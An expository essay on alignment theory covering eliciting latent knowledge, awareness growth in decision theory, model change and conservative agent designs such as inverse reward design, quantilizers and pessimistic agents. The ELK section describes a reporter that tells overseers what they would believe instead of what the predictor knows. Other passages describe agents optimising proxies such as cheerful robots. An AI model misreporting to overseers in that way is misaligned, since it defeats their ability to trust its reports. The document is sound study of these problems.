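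The two also disagree about what a natural concept of good would look like. Alfour says that if morality were like integration in mathematics, there would be a standard definition and whole classes of solved problems. davidad replies that mathematicians could find the area of a circle centuries before anyone formally defined an integral. He suggests that the rights to life and property are early successes of this kind. Alfour thinks those rights have too many qualifications to count as successes.

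Alfour lists developments that would change his mind, including reliable solutions to coordination problems, widely accepted answers to questions such as abortion and euthanasia, and a way of dividing morality into parts that clears up much of our confusion. davidad predicts that confusion about the classic moral dilemmas will have largely dissolved by 2032. This offers a way to test the disagreement, though slow progress would also fit the view that people have to choose some of these answers rather than discover them.

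A quicker test would be to ask one model the same moral questions in several languages. One reader reported that early versions of the Chinese model DeepSeek moralised more about drug use when asked in Russian. This is only an anecdote, but systematic differences like this would suggest that a model had learned several communities' ideas of good rather than a single concept behind them.

### Learning a translator from easy cases

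Even if a network contains the right concept, people still have to find it. The Alignment Research Center, a research non-profit, posed a version of this problem in 2021 called *eliciting latent knowledge*. An AI guards a diamond in a vault, and a network called the *predictor* forecasts what the vault's camera will show if the AI follows a given plan. If a thief would take the diamond and put a photograph of it in front of the camera, the forecast video would still show a diamond, although the predictor may represent internally that the diamond is gone.

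Researchers want to train a second program, the *reporter*, to answer "Is the diamond in the vault?" using the predictor's internal calculations. But people can supply correct answers only for easy cases. A reporter that works out what a person would believe after watching the video fits those answers just as well as one that uses the predictor's information about the diamond.

*Implications of automated ontology identification* argues that an automatic method for finding a trustworthy reporter would be implausibly powerful. The method would have to meet two requirements:

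- *Safety*: the reporter never answers "yes" when the true answer is "no", though it may make the opposite mistake.
- *Generalisation*: the reporter correctly answers "yes" in at least one case beyond the easy ones people have labelled.

Researchers could extend these modest-looking results by applying the method repeatedly. When the reporter answers "yes" in a new case, the answer must be correct, so they can add that case to the easy set. They then train a new predictor and find a new reporter, which handles at least one more case. If they can always find a suitable predictor, they should be able to repeat these steps until the method covers every case.

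Some of those cases will be so strange that people would have to revise their concepts to describe them, and how they revise them depends on what they value. The training data contained only factual answers about easy cases, so it is unclear where a method would get the information about people's values. The conclusion is that no method could meet both requirements using a narrow set of answers, though the argument is not a formal proof.

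The repetition is the weakest part. One reader described a method that keeps improving forever but achieves almost nothing. If the task is to classify essays, the reporter might learn each round to ignore one more blank space at the end of an essay. It would handle new cases every time but never learn to classify a harder essay. Other readers pointed out that repetition can't add information missing from the original answers. The reply was that the rounds might be steps in a long calculation that works out what those answers already implied, so the question is how much they imply.

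A simpler argument works without repetition. Two possible worlds could have the same answers to all the easy cases but different answers to one hard case. A reporter that has seen only the easy answers can't safely say "yes" to the hard case in either world. The reply in the discussion was that this reasoning would also rule out ordinary learning, since pictures labelled "cat" and "dog" never quite prove which distinction the labeller had in mind. But ordinary learning comes with no guarantee against error. A designer who wants that guarantee has to assume something about the world or the concept beyond the labelled answers.

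Readers also noticed that the meaning of "case" changes during the argument. At first it covers only questions with clear factual answers, which excludes cases such as a diamond ground to dust inside the vault. Later, a reporter's ability to extend human concepts to unfamiliar situations, where the question may have no clear answer, is treated as suspicious. If the first restriction holds throughout, a reporter could answer every question it has to without knowing how people would extend their concepts.

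The reporter could therefore answer the easy cases and some clear but difficult ones, and call everything else ambiguous. A planner would then choose only plans for which the reporter gives a clear "yes". For example, we can make sure that nobody is burning in a volcano without deciding, for every possible arrangement of molecules, whether it counts as a person.

But under this proposal the reporter has to know when to decline, which also depends on people's values. Suppose a robot surgeon turns a pet dog into its exact mirror image, down to the molecules. The dog will starve because its mirror-image body can't use any food on Earth, so answering "yes" to "Is the dog healthy?" would be misleading, even though every organ works. Turning the diamond into its mirror image would make no difference to its owner, and moving or rotating the dog would be harmless, so the reporter can't tell from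 the geometry alone which changes matter.

A cautious reporter could refuse to answer whenever a situation differs from its examples in a new way. It would then refuse questions about the mirrored dog, but also about the mirrored diamond and many other harmless cases, which would make the system less useful. Designers could recover some of that usefulness by having the reporter answer more questions about each plan. The factual answer to "Will the dog be able to eat?" reveals the problem, but only if somebody thinks to ask.

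Natural latents might supply some of the missing information for concepts such as "diamond". If any good model has to represent carbon structure, that is a reason for the reporter to extend the concept beyond its examples. "Healthy" is harder, because a biologist who knew everything about the mirrored dog's organs might still call it healthy until they considered what it could eat.

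## Beliefs and preferences when new possibilities appear

Asking whether the mirrored dog will be able to eat helps only if somebody thinks of the question. A vet who has never heard of mirror-image molecules gives no probability at all to the dog starving because of them, since the vet has never thought of that outcome. Decision theorists call coming to conceive of such an outcome *awareness growth*, and they have asked how it should affect a person's other beliefs and preferences.

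### Why Bayes' rule gives no answer

The usual Bayesian rule for learning is *conditionalisation*. After learning that E is true, a person should give each proposition X the probability

P(X | E) = P(X & E)/P(E).

When a Bayesian agent learns E, it rules out the possibilities in which E is false and shares their probability among the rest. This can't add a new possibility. If the agent is certain that either A or B will happen, then P(A or B) = 1 whatever it learns, and a third outcome that excludes both must have probability 0. An ideal agent whose prior covered every possible model would avoid this problem, but real agents start with only some of those models.

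Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, describe two ways a list of possibilities can grow. Someone is going to the cinema without knowing what is on. She has considered that the film might be French or German, and a thriller or a comedy, which makes four combinations. If she realises that it might also be a drama, she adds two more, which is called *expansion*. If she realises instead that the dialogue might be easy or hard to follow, each of the four combinations splits in two. Decision theorists call this *refinement*, a narrower use of the word than Armstrong's.

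### Keeping the old ratios

The economists Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, proposed that the old possibilities should keep the same probabilities relative to one another. One of their examples of awareness growth is Columbus's voyage. Suppose a backer gives probability 0.6 to A, that the ships reach India, and 0.4 to B, that they turn back. Then it occurs to him that they might find an unknown continent, C, and he gives this 0.2. A and B share the remaining 0.8 in their old proportions:

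P⁺(A) = 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48

P⁺(B) = 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32

A is still one and a half times as likely as B. If the backer later learns that there is no such continent, conditionalisation returns his probabilities for A and B to 0.48/0.8 = 0.6 and 0.32/0.8 = 0.4. The new rule gets its name from doing this step in reverse.

Karni and Vierø derive the rule from axioms about choice. They assume that a person maximises expected utility both before and after the discovery, and they connect the two sets of preferences with further axioms. For a newly discovered outcome, these are:

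- *Invariant risk preferences*: the person ranks lotteries over the old outcomes as before.
- *Awareness consistency*: if two options differ only in the old possibilities and give the same result in every new one, the person ranks them as before.

The second axiom fixes the ratios. Suppose the backer's utility is proportional to money. He is indifferent between a bet that pays 2 ducats if A happens and one that pays 3 ducats if B happens, because 0.6 × 2 = 0.4 × 3. Once he has thought of the continent, let both bets also pay k ducats if C happens. By the axiom he is still indifferent, so

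2P⁺(A) + kP⁺(C) = 3P⁺(B) + kP⁺(C),

and P⁺(A)/P⁺(B) is still 3/2.

In this theory, a possibility, called a *state*, specifies what would result from every available action. Two actions, each with the same two possible outcomes, therefore give 2² = 4 states. Adding a third outcome gives 3² = 9 states. The original four become less probable to make room for the five new ones, but the ratios between their probabilities stay the same. Adding a third action instead gives 2³ = 8 states, because each old state splits in two according to what the new action would lead to. The probabilities of those two states add up to the old state's probability.

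The theory also covers links that people had considered impossible. French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away, without realising that the bowls bred the mosquitoes that carried yellow fever. They already knew about the bowls and the fever, but they needed to raise the probability of a connection between them from zero, which conditionalisation can't do either.

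### What the axioms leave open

The axioms don't determine the probability of the new possibility. The backer could have given the continent a probability of 0.02 or 0.9 and still kept the ratio of A to B. Karni and Vierø acknowledge this but argue that it isn't a weakness particular to their theory, because ordinary Bayesian theory doesn't supply a person's starting probabilities either.

The value of the new outcome is also open, and this matters more for an agent's goals. The new utility function has to agree with the old one about the old outcomes, and the axioms place no other condition on it. Suppose the backer assigns a utility of 100 to reaching India, 0 to turning back and 50 to keeping his money at home. The voyage is worth 60 to him at first, so he pays for it. After he thinks of the continent, it is worth

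0.48 × 100 + 0.32 × 0 + 0.2u = 48 + 0.2u,

where u is the utility of finding the continent. He should pay only if u is above 10, and nothing in his old preferences tells him whether it is. Armstrong's refactorings leave the value of new situations open in the same way.

Invariant risk preferences also depend on the theory's assumption that a discovery can add outcomes but never split an existing one. The diver's "full tank" turned out to be two outcomes, a tank of air and a tank of pure nitrogen. The diver's earlier choices among lotteries with a full tank as the prize don't show how to rank the two.

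In a later paper with Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020), Karni relaxed a different assumption and allowed a discovery to rule out states that had seemed possible. For example, the backer might realise that a continent would block the way to India.

### When a new possibility bears on the old ones

Steele and Stefánsson object that a new possibility can be evidence about the old ones. In one of their examples, a man sees his partner, who had told him she was working late, go into his best friend's house. Suppose he gives a probability of 0.8 to an affair and 0.2 to their just being friends. Then someone suggests something that hadn't occurred to him, that they might be planning a surprise party for his birthday. He gives this 0.5, and assumes that if it is true they are just friends. He divides the other 0.5 in the old proportions, giving 0.4 to an affair and 0.1 to friendship without a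 party.

Friendship now has a total probability of 0.6. The ratio of affair to friendship has gone from 4:1 to 2:3, and the man doesn't seem to have made a mistake.

A defender can reply that the man applied the rule to the wrong propositions. The states in Karni and Vierø's theory exclude one another, so the old state was really "friends, and no party". The ratio of "affair" to that state is still 4:1. Steele and Stefánsson accept that the rule may be defensible in such a restricted setting, but they reject the broader claim that it holds for old beliefs in general, which the philosopher Richard Bradley defended in 2017. Another difficulty with the reply is that the man had one belief about friendship before the suggestion, and he now has to decide which of his new, more specific propositions corresponds to it.

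Refinement is harder for the defender, because it may leave no old possibilities untouched. Suppose the cinema-goer thinks that a thriller and a comedy are equally likely. When she realises that the dialogue could be easy or hard, she remembers that the owner is rather simple-minded and gives 0.8 to easy. She associates easy dialogue with thrillers, so she gives a thriller 0.7 if the dialogue is easy and 0.3 if it is hard. The probability of a thriller is now

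0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62.

Every old combination has split, so she can't preserve the old ratio by setting the new cases aside.

Defenders might say that she should have drawn this conclusion earlier, since she already knew about the owner. Steele and Stefánsson answer that she couldn't have, because she lacked the idea that dialogue varies in difficulty. Another reply divides the change into two events, so that her awareness first grows without changing the ratios, and then she learns something that changes them. Steele and Stefánsson find this artificial because nothing prompts the second event. Even if the division is legitimate, a rule that governs only the first event doesn't tell her what to believe after the second.

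Mahtani (2020), in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, raises a more basic difficulty with two cases that have the same logical structure. In the first, a guest is staying in a flat that Bob, a tenant, shares with his landlord. The guest hears singing in the shower and thinks it is equally likely to be either of them. Then it occurs to the guest that there might be another tenant. In the second case, someone is about to see the toss of a fair ten-pence coin and believes that the tails side always shows a lion. Then they learn that some of these coins show Stonehenge instead. If the new possibility gets 0.2 in each case, the natural changes are:

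| Case | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Singer | Landlord 0.5, Bob 0.5 | Landlord 0.4, Bob 0.4, other tenant 0.2 |
| Coin | Heads 0.5, lion 0.5 | Heads 0.5, lion 0.3, Stonehenge 0.2 |

The landlord and Bob remain equally likely to be singing, while the probability that a tenant is singing rises from 0.5 to 0.6. In the coin example, heads and tails remain equally likely, and the probability of the lion falls. But Bob stands in the same logical relation to "tenant" as the lion does to "tails", and the old probabilities are the same too. A rule that uses only logical relations and old probabilities therefore can't give the right answer in both cases.

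Mahtani thinks that people already have attitudes towards possibilities they haven't consciously considered. Suppose a visitor to a flat hears a third person shout from the shower that he is a tenant too. A first-time visitor to what looks like communal housing would be mildly surprised, while an old friend who had often stayed there would be astonished. Neither had thought of another tenant, so the difference in their surprise must come from something already in their minds. Mahtani suggests that these attitudes determine how beliefs should change, but she only sketches how, and she sets aside radically new concepts.

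Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, responds to Mahtani's cases by dividing awareness growth into two stages. A person first revises the set of possibilities, then extends their probabilities to it. In the coin case, the first stage would presumably establish that Stonehenge is another way to land tails, while the other tenant is another suspect. A rule like reverse Bayesianism may then still work in the second stage, but much of the difficulty moves to the first. De Blanc's agent faces a similar problem until it has matched its old states to its new ones.

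### When old beliefs lose their authority

Pettigrew (2022), in *How Should your Beliefs Change When your Awareness Grows?*, takes six arguments that all support conditionalisation and applies them to awareness growth. The arguments come in pairs, and the pairs now disagree:

- Two of them compare the expected results of different plans for updating. The person would have to know what each plan leads to in each situation on her list, but those situations don't specify what she will think of next. These arguments therefore allow any change of belief.
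- Two more show that her current probabilities should be a weighted average of the ones she plans to adopt. Otherwise, someone could offer her bets that together guarantee a loss, or she could have had more accurate beliefs for certain. This rules out very little. She may plan to move from 1/2 to 7/12 after one discovery if she plans to move to 5/12 after another.
- The last two ask which new probabilities look best from the standpoint of the old ones. After a refinement, the old ones recommend themselves, so she should keep them. After an expansion, the calculation breaks down because her old list didn't cover every case.

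Pettigrew thinks the last pair is too strict about refinement, because it assumes that she should still rely on her old probabilities. A discovery can lead her to stop relying on them. He thinks this typically happens when she realises that she would have started from different probabilities, and so reached different conclusions from her evidence, if she had known about the possibility from the beginning.

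Reconsidering old evidence this way would explain why the man changed his mind about the affair. Suppose that before he saw anything, he gave an affair a probability of 0.1 and friendship 0.9. He thought the sighting had a probability of 0.36 if there was an affair and 0.01 if there wasn't. Multiplying gives 0.036 and 0.009, the ratio of 4:1. A surprise party gives friends another reason to meet in secret. If this raises the probability of the sighting under friendship to 0.06, the products are 0.036 and 0.054, a ratio of 2:3. His starting ratio of 1:9 hasn't changed, but the sighting is now much weaker evidence of an affair. He can work this out only if he remembers the evidence as well as his conclusion, just as Armstrong's sorting robot needs its original training data.

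Starting again is less helpful when there is no evidence to reconsider. In one of Pettigrew's examples, someone who knows nothing about Jan's politics assigns a probability of 1/3 to each of three possibilities: that she is a liberal, a centrist or a conservative. On learning that there are two kinds of liberal, this person assigns 1/4 to each of the four categories, so the probability that Jan is a liberal rises to 1/2. Pettigrew considers this reasonable. But if the person had learned about two kinds of conservative instead, the same reasoning would have made Jan more likely to be a conservative than a liberal. It seems odd that learning how a political category is divided should change someone's beliefs about Jan so much.

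Pettigrew doesn't think there is a rule for when old beliefs should stop constraining new ones. In most cases he expects only related beliefs to be affected, since learning of a new political category gives nobody a reason to revise their beliefs about breakfast or the number of white rhinos. His view fits the counterexamples well, but it offers little guidance to anyone specifying in advance how an agent should change its beliefs.

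### Planning for discoveries nobody can describe

Nobody can plan how to respond to a specific new possibility without already having thought of it. As Pettigrew points out, a guest who wonders how to react to the idea of a second tenant has just had the idea. But people can expect to discover something without knowing what, and economists have tried to represent this *awareness of unawareness*.

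The simplest method is to add a *catch-all*, a possibility that means "none of the above". Simon Grant and John Quiggin base its probability on how limited the agent's awareness has proved in the past. Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø, who developed reverse Bayesianism, later also assigned a utility to undiscovered outcomes, even though the agent can't describe them and they may not exist.

Suppose that before anyone mentions a continent, the backer reserves a probability of 0.1 for something he hasn't thought of, and let v be its utility. The probability of reaching India is now 0.54, so the voyage is worth 54 + 0.1v. If staying at home carries no such risk, he should pay for the voyage when v is above −40. Here v measures how hopeful or afraid he is about the unknown. An economist could in principle estimate it from his choices, but the theory doesn't specify what it should be.

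A person who suspects that her list is incomplete might also not settle on a single set of probabilities. In a model by Asen Kochov, which Karni and Vierø describe, she has several sets and updates them as her picture of the situation becomes more precise.

Steele and Stefánsson doubt that a catch-all makes sense from a person's own point of view. To know what "everything else" covers, the person would need some grasp of everything, including the possibilities they can't articulate. Steele and Stefánsson allow that people may have beliefs about a catch-all but deny that rationality clearly requires them. De Canson, in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, argues that the case against catch-alls fails. In her view, awareness growth is an increase in a person's ability to tell possibilities apart, which orthodox Bayesianism can represent well.

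With a catch-all outcome, "something else", finding a continent was already included from the start, so every expansion becomes a refinement. This removes the formal obstacle to Bayesian updating. The backer still has to decide how much of the catch-all's 0.1 probability to assign to the continent, and what utility to give it now that he can describe it.

Unforeseen discoveries cause particular trouble for an agent that commits to a plan. *Open-minded updatelessness* gives the example of a board-game player who discovers a crucial rule mid-game. The earlier an agent commits, the less time it has to think of considerations that would have changed the plan. The essay warns that advanced AI systems could make catastrophic commitments in bargaining because they had not conceived of the other side's idea of fairness.

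### Learning when the world may have changed

The relationships in a model can also change because of something the model leaves out. A model in which a switch controls the lights is correct until the power fails. *Model Change and Methodological Virtues in Scientific Inference* (Kummerfeld and Danks, 2013) examines how well a learning method can cope with such changes when it is not told about them.

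Their main real case is the collapse of the cod fishery off Newfoundland and Labrador in 1992. Scientists estimated the number of fish from what boats caught for a given amount of effort, using the formula

catch per unit of effort = q × fish.

The scientists assumed that q was constant, and until 1974 their estimates were accurate. Then crews got better equipment and learned the area, and the shrinking cod population gathered in dense pockets. If q doubles, boats can catch as much as before from half as many fish, so the formula gives the same estimate even though half the fish are gone. Two scientific surveys gave much lower numbers, but the scientists averaged them with the catch-based estimates, and the result was still far too high.

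Kummerfeld and Danks define two virtues that a statistical method might have:

- A method is *consistent* if, when the true model never changes, its answer gets as close as we like to the truth with a probability that approaches 1 as data accumulate.
- A method is *diligent* if it has some minimum chance of getting close to the new truth within a fixed number of observations after a change. The number can depend on the change and on how close the answer must be, but not on how much old data the method has seen.

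Suppose we want to estimate the average of a noisy quantity, and the true average jumps from 0 to 10. One method takes the mean of all the data so far. After 1,000 old observations, it needs about 9,000 new ones to reach 9, and after a million old observations it needs about 9 million. This method is consistent but not diligent. Another method takes the mean of the last 100 observations. It is diligent because the old observations stop affecting the estimate after 100 new ones, however many there were. But the estimate never becomes more precise than 100 observations allow, so the method isn't consistent.

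Kummerfeld and Danks prove that, except in special cases, no statistical method can be both diligent and consistent. Suppose, for example, that a method has to distinguish a fair coin from one that lands heads 90% of the time. If the method is diligent, then once the coin becomes biased, some number of flips, say 20, gives it a real chance of switching its answer from "fair" to "biased", even if the coin had been fair for the previous billion flips. So some runs of 20 flips must make it switch. But a fair coin also produces each of those runs with probability 1/2²⁰, or about one in a million. Even if the coin stays fair for ever, the method will sometimes switch wrongly, so its probability of error never falls towards 0 and it isn't consistent.

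This reasoning requires that the old model could have produced the new data by chance. If the new data were impossible under the old model, as they might be in a system without noise, a method can detect the change with certainty and have both virtues. A weaker virtue, *responsiveness*, allows the recovery time to grow with the amount of old data. The mean of all the data is both responsive and consistent, but it may recover too slowly for managing a fishery.

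A Bayesian could try to avoid the conflict by including hypotheses in which the model changes over time. Kummerfeld and Danks object that there would be too many such hypotheses. With two models and a possible change every year, there are over a billion possible histories after 30 years. Assuming the same small chance of a change each year makes the calculation manageable, but then the Bayesian never becomes certain that the current model will last, and gives up consistency to gain diligence.

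Scientists can also add the missing factor to the model. If fishing technology is a variable, better equipment changes its value but not the model itself. But someone first has to think of technology and collect data on it. Reverse Bayesianism would then give the scientists a way to adjust their old probabilities, but it has no rule for when to start looking for a missing factor.

Kummerfeld and Danks recommend choosing a method by comparing the harm from missing a real change with the harm from reacting to one that didn't happen. The scientists missed the change in q and lost the fishery. If they had relied more on the recent surveys, they might have set catch limits too low in some years, but that would have cost the crews only part of their income.

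## How to act while the goal is underdefined

The scientists who managed the Newfoundland cod fishery had to set a catch limit every year, whether or not they trusted their formula. An agent with an underdefined goal is often in the same position, because doing nothing is also a choice. It has to notice that its goal doesn't settle what to do, and then choose an action that will turn out tolerably whatever the goal meant.

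### Detecting disagreement

The test for splintering can serve as an alarm. Before the agent carries out a plan, it scores the plan by several candidate reward functions that all fit its training. (Researchers have built algorithms for finding such functions.) If the scores are close, it can go ahead. If they are far apart, its training doesn't determine whether the plan is good. The agent has to start from its training each time, because a conflict can go unnoticed over a series of changes that look natural.

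An alarm like this ignores most novelty. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, pointed out to Armstrong that the Bitcoin blockchain, a public record of transactions, reaches a record length almost every day. An alarm for new situations would ring constantly. But reasonable interpretations of a goal rarely involve the blockchain, so its growth doesn't make them diverge. One reader of Armstrong's 2020 work compared the two kinds of alarm to feelings. People feel surprised or confused when their model of the world has to change, and torn when their values conflict.

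Armstrong applies the same check to people's explanations of an AI. Suppose engineers think a network recognises pandas by white hair on the body and black hair on the arms. They test this explanation on familiar pictures, some that fit the pattern and some that don't, and confirm that it matches the network's answers. Later, someone alters a picture of a panda so that the network labels it a gibbon. The answer no longer matches the explanation, which is a reason to alert the engineers even if nobody can yet tell whether the answer or the explanation is wrong.

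The alarm fails if all the candidate interpretations share a mistake, such as counting cheerful humanoid robots as happy people. Armstrong told AXRP that including the right interpretation among the candidates may be harder than picking it out. He thinks most of the problem is solved if an AI is already unsure whether people want happy humans or videos of happy humans.

Another reader objected more broadly that machine learning's many measures of uncertainty are very good at preventing failures, but will disappoint anyone who expects them to catch every unknown danger in advance. Armstrong replied that detection is a matter of degree and only one part of handling such situations. That is a sensible way to use detection, but it concedes that some dangers will be missed.

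### Choosing by the worst case

Suppose an agent at a dive shop has the goal of filling a tank with gas. It can fill the tank quickly with nitrogen or slowly with air. Its designers may have meant any gas, or only a gas that the diver can breathe. The agent can also ask them, which costs 1 for the delay and tells it which they meant, so that it can then choose the better gas. With some invented scores, its options are:

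| Option | If any gas will do | If the diver has to breathe it | Average at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen | 10 | −100 | −45 |
| Air | 4 | 3 | 3.5 |
| Ask first | 9 | 2 | 5.5 |

An agent that chooses by the worst case ignores the odds and compares each option's lowest score. If it can't ask, it chooses air, because air's lowest score is 3, which is better than −100.

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, use this rule to protect a robot from its designer's omissions. The robot treats the reward function she wrote as evidence about what she wants, not as a definition of it. She presumably chose the function because it produced good behaviour in the training environment. If what she really wants is w, the probability that she would write this function is therefore proportional to

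exp(β·V(w)),

where V(w) is how well the robot's behaviour in training scores by w, and β measures how good she is at designing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each candidate w.

If the training environment contained no lava, a candidate reward function that penalises lava and one that rewards it lead to the same behaviour there. The designer's function is therefore no evidence for one over the other, and the robot remains unsure about lava even if that function happens to give lava a definite score. Averaging the candidates would discard this uncertainty, because a penalty and an equal bonus cancel out, and the robot would drive straight across the lava. Instead, it samples candidates and takes the route with the best worst-case score.

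Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in simulated grids of dirt and grass. Lava covered 5% of the test maps but never appeared in training. When the robot had a separate feature for lava, it reliably avoided the lava, unlike a robot that took the designer's reward literally. It also preferred targets that both of its sensors identified to cells that only one sensor identified as targets.

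In harder versions, the robot saw each cell only as a list of 50 numbers, and nobody had built a feature for lava. The method still worked well when the designer defined the reward directly on those numbers, but it did worse when a classifier first labelled each cell as dirt, grass or target and the designer defined the reward on those labels. In that case, the robot had to find a weighted sum of the 50 numbers that matched behaviour planned from the labels, and work out how unsure to be about it. The method also needs a candidate reward close to what the designer wants. If the robot had seen terrain only as amounts of red, green and blue, probably no weighted sum of the three would have expressed the designer's preferences.

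Worst-case choice is flawed because it can change when we add the same number to every score in one column of the table, even though this doesn't change which option is best under that column's interpretation. For example, if we subtract 10 from the "any gas" column and add 100 to the "breathe it" column, nitrogen scores 0 in both, while air scores −6 and 103. The worst-case choice therefore switches from air to nitrogen.

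The agent therefore needs a reference point before it can compare worst cases. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three:

- The robot's starting position gets the same score from every candidate, so a very unsure robot stays where it is.
- The average features of the robot's behaviour in training get the same score, so an unsure robot falls back on familiar behaviour. This worked best in their tests, probably because the test maps were so similar to the training map.
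- Each candidate compares a plan with the other plans available, which roughly measures how far the plan falls short of the best one.

A simplified version of the last comparison changes the choice in the dive shop. Nitrogen could fall short of the best gas by 103, air by 6, and asking by only 1, so an agent that minimises this shortfall will ask. The plain worst-case rule chooses air over asking, because the worst-case score in the table is 3 for air and 2 for asking.

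A cautious robot will also miss good surprises. If it avoids lava because it has never seen any, it will avoid a pot of gold for the same reason. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) compares the worst-case rule with one that subtracts 100 times the variance of the candidates' scores. The variance penalty can reject options that the worst-case rule would accept. If a new option is equally likely to be worth 10 or 1,000, the worst-case rule ranks it above air, but the penalty rules it out because its variance is about 245,000. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect follow-up questions to the designer to be essential.

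### Quantilizers and pessimistic agents

Other designs limit how hard the agent optimises. A *quantilizer* starts with a range of actions that people trust, such as those a careful employee might take. It ranks them by reward and picks one at random from the top fraction q. If one trusted action in a million would be disastrous and q is 1%, the chance of picking the disastrous action is at most 1 in 10,000, however high its reward. An agent that always took the top-ranked action would pick the disastrous one every time if it ranked first.

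In the dive shop, suppose there are 100 trusted ways to fill a tank, one of which uses nitrogen, and the agent wrongly ranks them by the "any gas" scores. Picking from the top 10 is really worth

0.1 × (−100) + 0.9 × 3 = −7.3.

Picking from the top 50 is worth 0.94.

Armstrong argues in *"How conservative" should the partial maximisers be?* that nobody has a principled way to set q. Results might collapse as soon as q falls below some level, or a much smaller q might be harmless. Designers can't plot the results to find out which is true, because they would need a full definition of what they want. Small risks also add up. An agent that makes 10,000 independent choices, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster, has about a 63% chance of causing at least one. People trust a range of actions because of how those actions have turned out before, so a change in circumstances can make the range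 itself unsafe.

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, apply worst-case choice to whole models of the world, which predict rewards as well as observations. Their idealised agent collects its most probable models until their combined probability reaches a threshold β, then chooses the plan with the highest worst-case expected reward across those models. It can also let a *mentor*, a person or a trusted program, choose an action. It is more likely to defer when the mentor might earn much more reward than its own cautious plan would, and it always defers when all its own plans have a worst-case expected reward of zero.

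Cohen and Hutter prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably won't cause something that has never happened before, even if nobody has described the danger to it. For any event E that a reasonably fast program could recognise, such as the first explosion at the dive shop, the agent has both the true model and a variant that makes the same predictions until E happens, then predicts zero reward forever after. Until E happens, observations can't distinguish the two models, so the variant's probability stays in a fixed ratio c to the true model's. If β is close enough to 1, the agent always consults the variant. Any plan that would cause E then has a worst-case reward of zero, so the agent picks another plan or leaves the choice to the mentor.

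The chance that the agent is ever the first to cause E is at most

(1 − β)/(c·w),

where w is the true model's initial probability. Suppose w is one half, perhaps because the agent has already watched the mentor for a long time, and the variant is a million times less probable than the truth. To keep the risk below 1%, β has to be above 0.999999995.

This partly answers the objection about unknown dangers, since the designers don't have to list them. But the agent will be just as wary of unprecedented good events, such as the first cure for a disease, and people have to trust the mentor not to cause the disaster. The proof also assumes that the true world is among the agent's models. Cohen and Hutter show that the agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor and hardly ever needs help, but they can't say how long this takes. The general version is too demanding for any real computer.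 *Safety cases for Pessimism* describes a simpler approach, in which an adversary chooses the world-model from those that fit the data nearly as well as the best one.

Armstrong objects to β, as he does to q, because it doesn't specify when the agent should be careful. He imagines an AI that finds an unexpected red button connected to nuclear weapons. Pressing it might start a launch or cancel one, so the instruction "be more cautious" doesn't determine whether the AI should press it.

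### When to ask

Armstrong proposes that the agent act normally while the candidates agree, become conservative when its reward splinters, and become very conservative when it splinters badly. His measure of splintering could be applied in the dive shop. At even odds, the agent would expect a reward of 6.5 if it knew what the designers meant, but only 3.5 if it had to choose now. A question that reduces the reward by 1 is therefore worth asking, because the answer would raise the expected reward by 3.

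More generally, let p be the probability that any gas will do. The expected scores are

nitrogen: 110p − 100

air: 3 + p

asking: 2 + 7p.

The agent should ask when p is between 1/6 and about 0.99. Below 1/6, it should use air without asking, because the answer would probably be "air" anyway. Above 0.99, it should use nitrogen without asking. This upper limit depends heavily on the scores, and a dead diver is surely worse than −100. If we change −100 to −100,000, the agent should keep asking until p reaches about 0.99999.

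These figures assume that the designers' answer is always right. Suppose p is one half and they misunderstand the question 10% of the time. If they answer "any gas", p rises to 0.9, and air is still the better choice. The question would be worthless because the agent would use air whatever they answered. It would be worth asking only if they were right more than 96% of the time. This is a good reason to ask "Will anyone breathe this?" rather than a more abstract question about the meaning of "gas".

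Sometimes people have no answer to give. The same scores could describe an agent that has to free up space in a data centre, either by deleting idle copies of an uploaded person or by compressing other files. If nobody has settled whether idle copies matter, asking lowers the score by 1 and reveals nothing, so asking scores 2.5 and compressing the files without asking scores 3.5. The agent should compress the files and leave the question open. If it asks anyway, someone may make up an answer on the spot, and the agent could delete the copies as a result. It might still tell people that the question exists, so they can think about it before they have to decide.

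Armstrong told AXRP that asking people is a practical stopgap for current systems, not the aim of his approach. An agent can also look for a compromise between interpretations, such as by adding the logarithms of their scores. The sorting robot, for example, has to choose between red and smooth for each of 100 objects. If it adds the two scores, every mixture gets 100, but if it adds their logarithms, 50 of each is best and any plan that neglects one feature entirely gets the worst possible score. Armstrong thinks people compromise in a similar way. Few could say how many lives the *Mona Lisa* is worth, but most of their answers would lead to a world with both art and people.

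Filan objected that no compromise is possible between exact opposites. Someone who wants a high bank balance might, on a strange interpretation, want it high until the blockchain reaches a certain length and low after that. Once the blockchain reaches that length, no outcome is good under both this interpretation and the ordinary one. Armstrong agreed that directly opposed goals are very hard to combine, but said an agent should ignore a reversal that no evidence supports, much as scientists ignore "grue". That seems right, but the agent then needs a good way to filter interpretations before it compromises between them.

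### Keeping other features the same

Stuart Russell has warned that an optimiser will often push any variable its objective leaves out to an extreme value. All the candidate rewards could miss this, because none of them mentions the variable. In his 2020 work, Armstrong suggests an additional reward for staying close to the training situations:

R_M(e) = log Q(e),

where Q(e) is the probability of situation e in the training model. The logarithm of a probability is never positive, and it becomes more negative as the situation becomes rarer.

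To combine this with the original reward R, he suggests the product

(max R − R(e)) · log Q(e),

where max R is the highest reward in training. Unfortunately, this gives no penalty to a strange situation if it has the maximum reward. Suppose an AI has learned from equal numbers of happy and sad people, and its model gives cheerful robots a probability of one in a million:

| Situation | R | Q | Product | R + 0.1 × log Q |
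|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happy person | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.93 |
| Sad person | 0 | 0.5 | −0.69 | −0.07 |
| Cheerful robot | 1 | 0.000001 | 0 | −0.38 |

The product gives the robot and the happy person the same score. Armstrong also mentions adding a penalty to the reward. The last column shows that this solves the problem if the penalty is log Q itself, because the robot then scores lower than even the sad person. Adding the product to R instead would give the robot the same score as the happy person.

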